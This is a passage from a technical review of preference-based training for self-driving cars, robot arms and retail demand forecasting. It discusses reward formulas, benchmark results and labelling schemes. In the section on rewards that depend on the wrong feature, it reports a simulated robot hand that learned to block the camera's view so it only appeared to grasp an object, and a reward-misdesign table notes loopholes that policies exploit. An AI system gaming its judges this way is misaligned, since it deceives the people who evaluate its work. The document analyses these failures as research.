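Engineers can instead simulate each path and score the consequences. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real sensor recordings, does this over four seconds with the formula

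score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12.

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, D is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, and P, T and C measure progress, time to collision and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. Causing a collision makes the score zero. Otherwise, progress and time to collision count equally, so a path that makes full progress but comes dangerously close to another car scores 7/12, the same as safely standing still.

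Shang and colleagues built a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of 8,192 paths obtained by clustering human drives. They first trained it towards a target that combined the safety score with closeness to the human driver's path, then applied DPO. In each scene, they sampled 1,024 paths and chose the one with the best combined score.

For the rejected path, the researchers looked among paths with a safety score below 0.3 and chose the one closest to the human driver's. Rejecting the worst path would teach a trained model little, since that path might contain an error as obvious as leaving the road at full speed. Choosing an unsafe path that resembles the human's trains the model on a safety difference that imitation misses.

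On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 82.5 when it learned only from human paths, 87.2 when it learned only from the safety rules, and 88.8 when it learned from both. DPO raised the score to 89.3 when the rejected path was the worst one, and to 90.0 when it was a human-like but unsafe one. Human drivers score 94.8.

The same formula produced the labels and scored the test, so these gains mainly show that the model learned the formula. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a composite with preset weights cannot capture every risk. They also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it sees next. The model completed 30.6% of routes without a violation, barely more than the 30.0% of the best rival they list. Two other rivals drove much more comfortably. They report no closed-loop result without DPO, so DPO's contribution to closed-loop performance is unknown.

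### Driving style and measurable targets

Two safe drivers can behave differently, one waiting behind a cyclist and the other overtaking at the first gap. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method for personalising this choice. Several of them work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their experiments fit only one style, "aggressive", and do not model any individual driver.

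Situations where driving style matters were identified from records of drivers taking over from the automated system, sorted into classes such as "too conservative". The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving in such situations. The model generates eight paths for each scene, and GRPO reinforces those closest to the recorded aggressive path, giving equal weight to the average distance between the paths and the distance between their endpoints.

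Five professional annotators compared paths in 199 clips where the original model had clearly failed to match the driving style. They judged the tuned model at least as good as the original in 75% of cases, against 65% for a model tuned by ordinary supervised learning. Ties counted in a model's favour, so an unchanged model would have scored 100%. The 75% therefore means only that they judged the original better in about a quarter of cases.

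The annotators judged which path was more aggressive, not which one they would rather ride in. In one scene, the original model tends to stay behind the vulnerable road users ahead, while the tuned model uses the oncoming lane to pass them. Li and colleagues report an excellent NAVSIM score of 94.0, but for a model pretrained without Li Auto's data. They don't report NAVSIM scores from before and after the aggressive tuning, so its effect on safety is unclear.

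Although this paper calls its reward human feedback, the reward is a measured distance from a recording. Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, uses almost the same reward and presents it as an alternative to human preferences:

−log(1 + average error) − log(1 + final error),

plus a reward for correctly formatted answers. The case for such targets is practical. They need no labellers, anyone can recompute them, and there is no learned reward model whose mistakes a policy could exploit. Oh first trained a vision-language model on 4,344 images of roadworks, then applied GRPO with another 1,086. The average error fell from 4.12% to 3.62% of the image size on straighter paths and from 5.31% to 4.83% on more curved ones.

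A second dataset, of unusual hazards, showed what this target misses. It has no recorded paths, so Oh checked how often and how deeply the predicted paths ran into boxes drawn around objects, and combined the results into a safety score where higher is better. The outcome depended on the mix of straight and curved examples used in GRPO:

| Straight : curved | Error on straighter paths | Safety score on hazards |
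|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 3.84% | 0.58 |
| 7 : 3 | 5.55% | 0.64 |
| 6 : 4 | 3.62% | 0.45 |

The mix with the lowest error was the least safe, and the one with the highest error was the safest. These scores only rank the tested models against each other. They aren't crash rates, partly because a path that overlaps a box in a flat image would not always hit the object. They still support the concession in *LaViPlan* that the recorded path is not always the safest. The paper suggests that future rewards should also account for safety, which would require someone to decide how heavily to penalize a collision.

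### The crash rate a reward accepts

Reward functions for autonomous driving have often been badly designed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and proposes eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning of a possible fault.

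| What to check for | Example or finding |
|---|---|
| Rewards for how to drive instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers, one of which penalises changing lanes even to avoid an erratic driver |
| Rankings that contradict human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | A racing car hugs the centre of the track because the reward pays for it |
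| Missing outcomes | Ignoring passengers can lead to jerky driving |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs overlap |
| Tuning the reward until behaviour looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The second check tests a reward against a preference pair. One reward gave a point per metre of progress and deducted only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. The researchers estimate that driving 500 metres and then crashing scores 501 points, and staying parked scores 0.

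The third check asks how many crashes would make driving only as good as staying parked. One published reward for crossing a junction gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car which never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. The totals are then:

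- successful crossing: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- staying put: −1

If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. Under this reward, a policy that crashes in one crossing out of six is as good as one that never sets off. That is about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 110 metres.

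Even a large crash penalty can leave the tolerated crash rate high. The tolerated share of crashes is 1.8/(penalty + 0.9), so a penalty of 1,000 would still allow one crash in 556 crossings. Lowering that rate to one in a million takes a penalty of about 1.8 million. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

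One reason engineers use mild crash penalties is that a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a severe penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights have a meaning outside the code. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

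The same calculation works for newer scores. Under NAVSIM's formula, a perfect drive scores 1, a crash 0 and standing still 7/12. A model that crashes in five scenes out of twelve and drives perfectly in the rest therefore has the same average as one that never moves. This matters when researchers rank models by their average score. It hardly affects the pairs in *DriveDPO*, because each path has already been simulated and those that crash score zero.

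The checks also apply to rewards learned from preferences, which nobody can inspect by reading a formula. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic validation, perhaps starting with software that generates critical scenarios.

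### Rolling through stop signs

Obeying the law is especially hard to express as a reward because common driving habits sometimes break it. Many people roll slowly through a stop sign when the road looks clear. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" in the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, cars could pass through all-way stops without stopping completely, but only under certain conditions. Hill (2022) reports seven conditions and rolling speeds between 0.1 and 5.6 miles per hour.

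The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla about the rolling-stop feature on 10 January 2022, according to Electrek's *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars* (2022). On 27 January, Tesla submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which covers 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature, and disabled it with a software update. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles for a wider set of faults, including failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

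The explicit conditions suggest that engineers wrote the 2022 behaviour as a rule, and there is no sign that preference training produced it. But preference training could easily produce something similar. If the recorded drivers rolled through stop signs, labels that reward closeness to their driving would favour doing the same, and so would labels for an aggressive style. The NAVSIM formula above has no term for stop signs, so rolling through an empty junction gains progress without a penalty. A human rater or a vision-language model might mark the trajectory down if they detected the violation. If a penalty were added to the reward, a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh it, whereas a hard constraint would forbid the violation altogether.

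The published research does not make clear how much preference training has influenced cars already on the road. Waymo and Li Auto both have vehicles in public traffic, and their staff helped write three of the papers above. But Tian and Goel tested their models in simulated traffic, Xu and colleagues used recorded scenes, and Li and colleagues compared planned paths offline. None reports that a model tuned this way drives a customer's car or a robotaxi. Li Auto's drivers have already contributed training data by taking over the wheel, though, and Li and colleagues plan to turn such takeovers into preference labels automatically.

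## How do robots learn from failures and human takeovers?

Several teams have turned takeovers into preference labels for robot arms. Many recent arms run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and outputs movements. Engineers first train the model to imitate people who steer the arm by remote control. Skilled operators seldom drop the cup, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from a drop.

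DPO could in principle use the arm's own failures as rejected examples. But *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles. One, which also arises with stock orders, is that an arm that has knocked over a cup can't go back and try another movement from the same state.

The other obstacle is that many of these models express movements as tokens, and a token's probability doesn't show how large an error would be. Suppose the arm should move 50 millimetres, and two models each give the correct token a probability of 40%. The first gives the remaining 60% to the token for 51 millimetres, while the second gives it to the token for 90 millimetres. A loss based on the correct token's probability is the same for both models, although the first model's error would be 1 millimetre and the second's would be 40 millimetres.

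### Labels from a takeover

In HAPO, a method from Xia and colleagues, an operator watches the robot arm and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The method labels the arm's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable, and the operator's corrections and all the arm's other actions as desirable.

Each action then has its own label, so training can use a version of KTO. The reference model is the policy from the start of the current training round.

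To deal with the second obstacle, the researchers convert the tokens back into movements and measure the distance e between the movement the policy now predicts and the recorded one. Each action's share of the total error in its training batch is w = e / Σe, and its weight in the loss is

- 1 − exp(−c·w) if the action is desirable
- exp(−c·w) if it is undesirable

where c is a constant that can differ between the two. With c = 5, a desirable action that accounts for 40% of the batch's error has a weight of 0.86, and one that accounts for 2% has a weight of 0.10. For undesirable actions, the weights are 0.14 and 0.90. Training therefore concentrates on good movements that the policy still gets wrong and bad movements that it would still make.

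The researchers tested HAPO on a real arm that had to pick up a square and fit it onto a stick. They started from a model trained on 100 demonstrations and collected 20 further attempts with takeovers. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

| Setting | Before | Imitating the corrections | Comparing whole attempts | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 65% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Stick in new positions | 25% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
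| Different tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Different stick colour | 25% | 25% | 45% | 55% |

The rise from 65% to 85% is only four more successes, so no single row is strong evidence, but HAPO did best in all four rows. It still failed 70% of the time when the tablecloth changed.

In simulation, HAPO raised average success over four tasks from 40.5% to 48%. KTO without the reweighting reached about 44%. Most of the difference between HAPO and KTO came from one task with a coffee machine, and they tied on two of the other three. DPO did worst, at 37%. Its rejected actions were the model's own predictions with random noise added, which probably didn't resemble the errors the arm makes.

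HAPO also preserved old skills better. After training on altered scenes, a model that imitated the corrections dropped from 39.3% to 30.7% on the original tasks, while HAPO rose to 45.3%.

### Which actions does the ten-step rule blame?

Xia and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so ten steps last half a second. An operator may need longer than that to notice a problem.

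Suppose the arm grips a cup too close to the rim and carries it towards the plate. Two seconds later the cup starts to slip, and the operator takes over. The rule labels the last half-second of carrying undesirable, although the carrying was fine, and labels the poor grip desirable. If the arm had already begun to lower the cup to safety, the rule would label that undesirable too. If a nervous operator steps in whenever the arm approaches a glass, approaches that would have ended well will be labelled undesirable.

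In HAPO, Xia and colleagues already exempt one type of action, gripper commands, from penalties because these commands can be correct even when the attempt fails. While the arm carries a cup, for example, every step includes a command to keep the gripper closed, and penalising that command would teach the arm to let go.

The reweighting can't separate the other harmless actions from the mistakes. All ten came from the policy itself, so at the start of training it predicts each of them almost exactly, and their weights are all close to 1. The expert actions that make up half of every training batch probably limit the damage, because many of them are the same ordinary reaching and carrying movements with the opposite label.

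*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs from takeovers without penalizing a window of earlier actions. While the operator has control, the software keeps recording what the policy would have done at each moment. It treats the operator's action as chosen and the policy's unexecuted proposal as rejected. Both belong to the same state, so they form a true preference pair. However, nobody sees where the rejected action would have led, so the takeover is the only evidence that it was worse. The pairs also begin only once the operator has stepped in, so they teach the arm more about getting out of trouble than about avoiding it.

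The preference part of the loss is

g(s) · ( ‖a − h‖ − ‖a − p‖ ),

where a is the action the policy now takes in state s, h is the operator's action and p is the rejected proposal. Minimising it moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own earlier one. The formula uses distances between movements instead of token probabilities, so it also avoids the second obstacle.

The factor g(s) controls how much the operator's preference counts. Its target is σ(Q(s,h) − Q(s,a)), where Q estimates the future reward from the operator's action h and the policy's action a. If Q is one point higher for the operator's action, the target is 0.73. The target is 0.5 when the two actions are equally good and lower when the policy's is better, so a clumsy operator's preference counts less as the policy improves. In states where nobody took over, training pushes g towards zero.

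Mo and colleagues trained a real robot arm on three tasks and then tested it without an operator. OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100% of trials, as did two rival methods. It pushed a ball to its target in 70% of trials, compared with 46% for the best rival, and moved a sandbag in 68%, compared with 66%. In the bell task, the reward was only for pressing the bell, so with ordinary reinforcement learning the arm tended to slide in from the side, which could tip the bell over. The arm learned to press from above from the operators' takeovers.

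Another test supports treating a takeover as a comparison rather than a demonstration. The researchers told operators to move the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal. Success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, but from 66% to 30% with a competing method that partly imitates the operator. However, preferences could not replace the task reward. When Mo and colleagues trained the policy on the preference loss alone, success on the bell task was only 34%.

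### Comparing whole attempts, or parts of them

GRAPE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares entire attempts. For each attempt τ with T steps, it computes

q(τ) = (1/T) · Σ log( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ),

the average change in the log-probability of the actions. The loss is −log σ(β(q(τ₊) − q(τ₋))) for a successful attempt τ₊ and a failed one τ₋ at the same instruction. This is DPO with an attempt in place of an answer. Xia and colleagues object that real attempts rarely start from identical conditions. Also, if the arm reaches, grasps and carries a cup perfectly but drops it beside the plate, GRAPE makes all of those actions less likely.

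*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai et al., 2025) divides each attempt into stages, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Fixed rules detect when each stage ends, for instance when the arm lifts the object above a certain height. The method compares attempts at a stage only if they completed the previous stage, so a bad placement no longer counts against a good grasp.

They also subtract a cost from each stage's q, such as the average distance between the gripper and the object, to help training tell better successes from worse ones, but this may have the opposite effect. The cost doesn't depend on the policy, so it can change only the size of an update. If the chosen stage costs much less than the rejected one, the update is smaller, as if the policy had already partly learned the pair. With β = 1 and a chosen stage that costs 1 less, the initial update is about half as large as with equal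 costs.

The results on two simulated benchmarks suggest that pairs add much less than trial and error:

| Training after imitation | SimplerEnv | ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| Pairs of whole attempts (GRAPE) | 43.9% | 18.0% |
| Pairs of stages | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 70.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with stage rewards | 94.6% | 93.4% |
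| Pairs of stages, then reinforcement learning with stage rewards | 98.0% | 96.4% |

With a different base model, GRAPE reduced success on SimplerEnv from 57.1% to 53.6%. But a simulator can run thousands of attempts and reset the scene automatically. Preference pairs may be more useful on a real arm, where each attempt takes time and a person has to reset the scene.

### Smoothness as a preference

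Reinforcement learning can make a robot arm succeed more often but move less smoothly. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated tasks, average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.374 m/s³ after imitation learning to 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning. Jerky movements wear out motors and can shake an object loose.

The remedy is mainly a reward formula that gives a failed attempt 0 and a successful one 1 − 0.2 × (average jerk). GRPO then compares attempts at the same instruction. Suppose four attempts have average jerks of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If all succeed, their rewards range only from 0.94 to 0.88, but their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the last one fails, the other three have nearly equal advantages of about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Smoothness therefore matters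 very little until the arm succeeds reliably, and a great deal after that.

Li and colleagues report that movements became 13.8% smoother than with standard reinforcement learning. Average success under changed lighting, background, layout or task wording also rose from 39.2% to 46.2%. They also tested a DPO version and propose generating its preference pairs automatically. Adding smoothness to that version raised success under the same changes from 39.2% to 44.8%. No person judged any of these movements, so "aligned" here means successful with low jerk. That target is sensible for most jobs, but a task such as shaking a bottle would need a different one.

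### Estimating whether each action helped

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a method called RECAP. RECAP estimates whether each action brought the robot closer to finishing its task, and uses no preference pairs.

After every attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. A second model, the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty if the attempt is likely to fail. An action's advantage is the predicted number of remaining steps before it, minus the number predicted 50 steps later, minus the 50 steps taken. If the prediction falls from 3,000 to 2,900, the advantage is +50, so the robot progressed faster than expected. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 3,100, the advantage is −150. This is the regret formula with its sign reversed, except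 that the value function reflects how people and earlier policies behaved rather than ideal behaviour.

The software then labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". For most tasks, the engineers set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions from the robot's own attempts count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that was associated with faster progress. Training doesn't use probability ratios, which is useful because this model produces continuous movements by gradually refining random noise, making their exact probabilities hard to compute.

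RECAP also uses takeovers, but it doesn't automatically label the actions before them as bad. In the example of the slipping cup, a good value function would drop at the poor grip, and the carrying could still be rated as positive. A bad value function would lead to the wrong actions being penalized, as happens in HAPO. RECAP always labels the operator's corrections as positive. This assumes that experts correct well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of corrections varies.

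The company tested RECAP on real robots with two arms, comparing it with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task:

- **Espresso:** The robot had to make a double shot within 200 seconds. Successes per hour more than doubled, and failures fell by about half. Training used 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections.
- **Varied laundry:** The robot trained on 11 kinds of item, but the test used button-up shirts, which are among the hardest. The gains were similar to those for espresso, though this was the only task on which final success stayed below about 90%.
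- **T-shirts and shorts:** Success was already high, but successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. These rounds included no corrections, because the robot was approaching the operators' own speed and they found it hard to improve on its movements.
- **Cardboard boxes:** Successes per hour fell after the first round of training, then reached twice the original level after the second. The robot folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within ten minutes.

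The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. A factory used its boxes for real packaging. This is stronger evidence of practical use than there is for the other methods.

In another experiment, the engineers required T-shirts to end up with the collar facing up, and laid them out in a way that often made the original policy fail. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this result came from reinforcement learning without interventions, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the operators contributed.

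RECAP outperformed PPO and a form of weighted imitation on the same T-shirt data. Amin and colleagues did not compare it with DPO or KTO, so we don't know how much of the improvement those methods could have achieved. The reward also reflects a judgement that speed matters. It subtracts a point for every step, so among folds that the raters accept, faster ones score higher.

### When the reward depends on the wrong feature

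A robot can also learn to satisfy whoever judges it without doing the task. In early work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Labellers who see only part of a scene can reward apparent success, and more labels from the same camera would only have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

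Correct labels can still mislead a reward model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Tien and colleagues, which found that learned rewards often rely on features that accompany success without causing it. Researchers call this causal confusion. Suppose a person always prefers clips in which an arm picks up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is always red. A reward model can fit every label by rewarding red. If the larger box is blue and the smaller one red the next day, the model favours the wrong one.

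Hwang and colleagues try to prevent it by collecting a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction. The reward model converts each clip into a list φ of the same length and splits it into two parts:

- the part along the reason, (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ
- the remainder, φ minus that part

If φ is (3, 4) and the reason ψ is (1, 0), φ splits into (3, 0), which lies along ψ, and (0, 4), which is perpendicular to it. Training then requires the part along the reason to account for the person's choice, and pushes the other part to contribute equally to both clips' rewards. If the first number reflects size and the second colour, colour can no longer explain the preference.

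They tested the idea on simulated tasks in which an arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and in the test they swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models working from camera images scored the correct clip higher:

| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
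| Pick up | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model that scored 5% had learned to judge almost entirely by colour. Reasons nearly eliminated this problem when the models received images, but helped less when they received numerical descriptions of the scene. With numerical descriptions, accuracy rose from 71% to 77% for picking up but fell from 91% to 86% for pulling.

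The improvement also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, but the reason was the same in all four, so size was the only feature that could fit the reason every time. If the larger cube had always been red, the model could have associated the word "larger" with red. Users would need to collect examples in which the misleading feature varies, which is hard if they don't know what it is.

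Reasons take extra effort to collect, but the method doesn't need one for every pair. In a version with two tasks, accuracy on picking up was 78% with reasons for a quarter of the pairs and 82% with reasons for all of them. However, a program wrote all of these reasons, and none were vague or mistaken.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons from people. For 350 pairs of routes driven by a simulated off-road robot, people chose the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Some versions also used regularisation, which here penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. Three annotators then compared routes from the resulting policies without knowing which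 was which. With the larger of two weights on the learned reward, the results were:

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons made the routes much more acceptable to people, but regularisation alone did at least as well without extra work from the labellers. With the smaller weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate (78.3%, against 75.0% for regularisation alone), though the annotators liked both about equally. It remains untested whether reasons from real people prevent causal confusion, because Nayak and colleagues did not repeat Hwang and colleagues' test of planting a misleading feature and then changing it.

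## Is a preferred forecast anything other than an accurate one?

Nobody can tell whether a forecast of next month's sales is good just by looking at it, the way an operator can see a robot arm drop a cup. The obvious test is to wait for the sales and measure the forecast's error, which seems to leave little for human preferences to add. Yet Qi and colleagues trained JD.com's TimeHF with what they call the first RLHF framework for time-series forecasting, and they describe it in enough detail to trace what people contributed.

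### Preferences between bare numbers

RLHF adjusts probabilities, and a model that outputs only "104 cases" doesn't provide any. As mentioned earlier, Qi and colleagues get round this by treating each forecast as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of one. They do the same with the two forecasts in a preference pair. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a forecast f is then −½(f − a)² around the chosen forecast a, and −½(f − b)² around the rejected forecast b. The first quantity is the reward, and training subtracts the second as a baseline. For a single day, the advantage is

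½(f − b)² − ½(f − a)² = (a − b)(f − (a + b)/2),

minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage.

Suppose the chosen forecast is 100 cases and the rejected one is 120. The advantage is 0 if the model forecasts 110, halfway between them, and 200 if it forecasts 100. But the advantage keeps growing as the forecast falls below 100, and reaches 600 at 80, because 80 is even further from 120, so something else has to stop the model from overshooting.

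The objective therefore includes two squared errors, one measured from each forecast in the pair:

γ · [ α(f − a)² + ω(f − b)² ].

Qi and colleagues print these errors with the same sign as the advantage, but the errors must act as penalties. Otherwise, giving the chosen forecast more weight would push the model away from it.

The best results came with α = 0.8 and ω = 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the "rejected" forecast attracts the model too. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two errors balance:

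f = (αa + ωb)/(α + ω) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 104.

The error terms alone would place the forecast a fifth of the way towards the rejected one, while the advantage term pushes it in the opposite direction. Together they put the optimum at 104 − 10/γ, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. When γ is 2.5, the optimum is exactly 100, so the pull towards the rejected forecast may help mainly by correcting the overshoot from the advantage term.

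Blending in the rejected forecast may also help because a worse forecast still contains information. If sales turn out to be 103, the chosen forecast is off by 3, the rejected one by 17 and the blend by only 1. Blending forecasts is an old technique, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that the M4 forecasting competition showed it to be effective. A rejected forecast is only the one further from the sales figure, whereas a chatbot's answer may be rejected because labellers found it harmful, and a chatbot company would hardly want its model to move a fifth of the way towards such an answer.

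### Who decided which forecast was good?

The main text of the TimeHF paper attributes the pairs to JD.com's data analysts. The analysts had built small forecasting models for particular kinds of product, and Qi and colleagues believe these models reflect their insights, experience and preferences. Training the large model on the pairs is supposed to pass on this tacit knowledge.

The appendix gives a different account. Business experts in areas such as books and electronics made forecasts from their own experience, and the team paired these with the large model's forecasts. The experts evaluated the pairs, but the forecast with the smaller error counted as the good one and the other as the bad one. The dataset has 4,532 such pairs, including 1,711 for food and lifestyle products and only 47 for fashion.

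Under this rule, an expert's forecast is rejected whenever the model's was closer to recorded sales. Experts therefore supplied candidate forecasts but didn't choose the preferred one. Their forecasts may still give the model information it lacked. For example, a bookseller may know that a film adaptation is about to come out, and forecast higher sales. But the bookseller has no way to express that running out would be worse than having copies left over.

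Engineers labelled pairs of model forecasts by hand for public datasets of electricity transformer readings. The feedback stage reduced mean squared error on these datasets by 0.8% to 3.9%.

### What did the feedback add?

Qi and colleagues tested a version with 300 million parameters on more than 30,000 JD.com products. The table shows how much more accurate it was than the company's existing system after each stage of training:

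| Products | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.47% | 10.98% | 14.77% |
| Best sellers | 16.86% | 17.99% | 20.08% |
| Seasonal | 6.25% | 9.62% | 14.42% |
| Slow sellers | 7.45% | 9.46% | 29.51% |
| New | −0.84% | 0.84% | 3.99% |

These are relative gains. If the old system had been 60% accurate, a gain of 14.77% would make the new one about 69% accurate. Nearly two thirds of the overall gain came before any fine-tuning, and the feedback stage added 3.79 percentage points. For slow sellers, which sell nothing on many days, it added 20 points.

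A comparison of training methods shows which parts of the feedback stage mattered:

| Method after supervised fine-tuning | Gain over the existing system |
|---|---|
| None | 10.98% |
| PPO | 10.98% |
| DPO | 11.15% |
| Advantage only | 12.34% |
| Advantage and error from the chosen forecast | 13.23% |
| Advantage and both errors | 14.77% |

PPO added nothing and DPO added almost nothing. About 40% of the improvement (1.54 of the 3.79 points) came from adding the error from the rejected forecast, which also pulled the model towards forecasts labelled as worse.

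The labels did matter. When both forecasts had equal weight in the error terms, the gain was 10.84%, slightly less than with no feedback. When the rejected forecast had more weight than the chosen one, the gain fell to 9.89%.

It is unclear whether the model learned anything from the pairs that it couldn't have learned from the sales figures. Someone had to know the actual sales to label a pair, so the team could have trained the model on those sales instead. An expert's forecast might be the better target, since it leaves out some of the chance variation in a single week's sales. Testing this would require extra training on actual sales for the same products, and Qi and colleagues report no such comparison.

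JD.com deployed TimeHF in December 2024 to replenish 20,000 products automatically. Qi and colleagues report that accuracy for these products improved by 33.21% over the previous system, more than twice the gain in the earlier test. A larger model can't explain much of the difference, since going from 300 million to 6 billion parameters raised the gain before fine-tuning only from 9.47% to 10.68%. The deployment also covered a different set of products, and the 33.21% figure doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the new model. It is good evidence that TimeHF forecasts better than its predecessor, but weak evidence about the effect of preference learning.

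### When the less accurate forecast is the better order

The accuracy measure gives the same score to a forecast that is too high as to one that is too low by the same amount. It divides the size of the error by total sales over the period an order has to cover, then subtracts the result from 100%. If 90 cases sell, forecasts of 60 and 120 are both 67% accurate.

Suppose demand is 90 cases, and each missing case costs a shop 9 in lost profit and annoyed customers, while each surplus case costs 1 in storage. Forecasts of 60 and 120 have the same error, but ordering 60 costs 270 and ordering 120 costs 30. Ordering 80 costs 90, although that forecast is off by only 10. Labeling preferences by forecast error would therefore rank 80 above 120, even though ordering 120 costs a third as much.

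The best order follows from considering one more case at a time. If the shop has already ordered q cases, another one saves 9 when demand exceeds q and wastes 1 when it doesn't. The shop should keep adding cases until the two balance:

9 × P(demand > q) = 1 × P(demand ≤ q).

This gives P(demand ≤ q) = 0.9, so the shop should order the 0.9 quantile of demand, the amount that will be enough nine times out of ten. In general, the right quantile is the cost of a missing case divided by the sum of the two costs.

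If demand averages 100 cases and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, that quantile is about 126. The two orders compare as follows:

| Order | Average error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 80 |
| 126 | 28 | 35 |

The better order is off by much more on average and costs less than half as much.

Labelling pairs by cost instead of error only partly solves the problem. Ordering 100 is cheaper than ordering 126 whenever demand is below 102.6, which happens on about 55% of days, so most labels would favour 100. Like labels based on error, these labels record which order was better but not by how much. This is a problem whenever pairs are ranked by outcome and rare losses are large, as they often are in operational decisions.

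A scoring rule keeps the size of the loss. The usual one for quantiles is the pinball loss. For the 0.9 quantile, it adds 0.9 for each unit of demand above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit below it, each a tenth of the shop's cost per unit. A model that minimises it learns to forecast the 0.9 quantile without any preference pairs.

Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model on the cost of the decision that its forecast leads to. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 example by Beichter and colleagues, who fine-tuned a general forecasting model called Moirai to reduce the cost of dispatch, the scheduling of electricity supply, instead of the forecast error.

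Training of this kind needs a smooth approximation of the cost. If a shop orders water in pallets of 50, forecasts of 101 and 149 cases both lead to an order of 150. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the order and its cost unchanged, so the true cost doesn't show which way to adjust the forecast. Beichter and colleagues used a differentiable substitute that changes gradually with the forecast.

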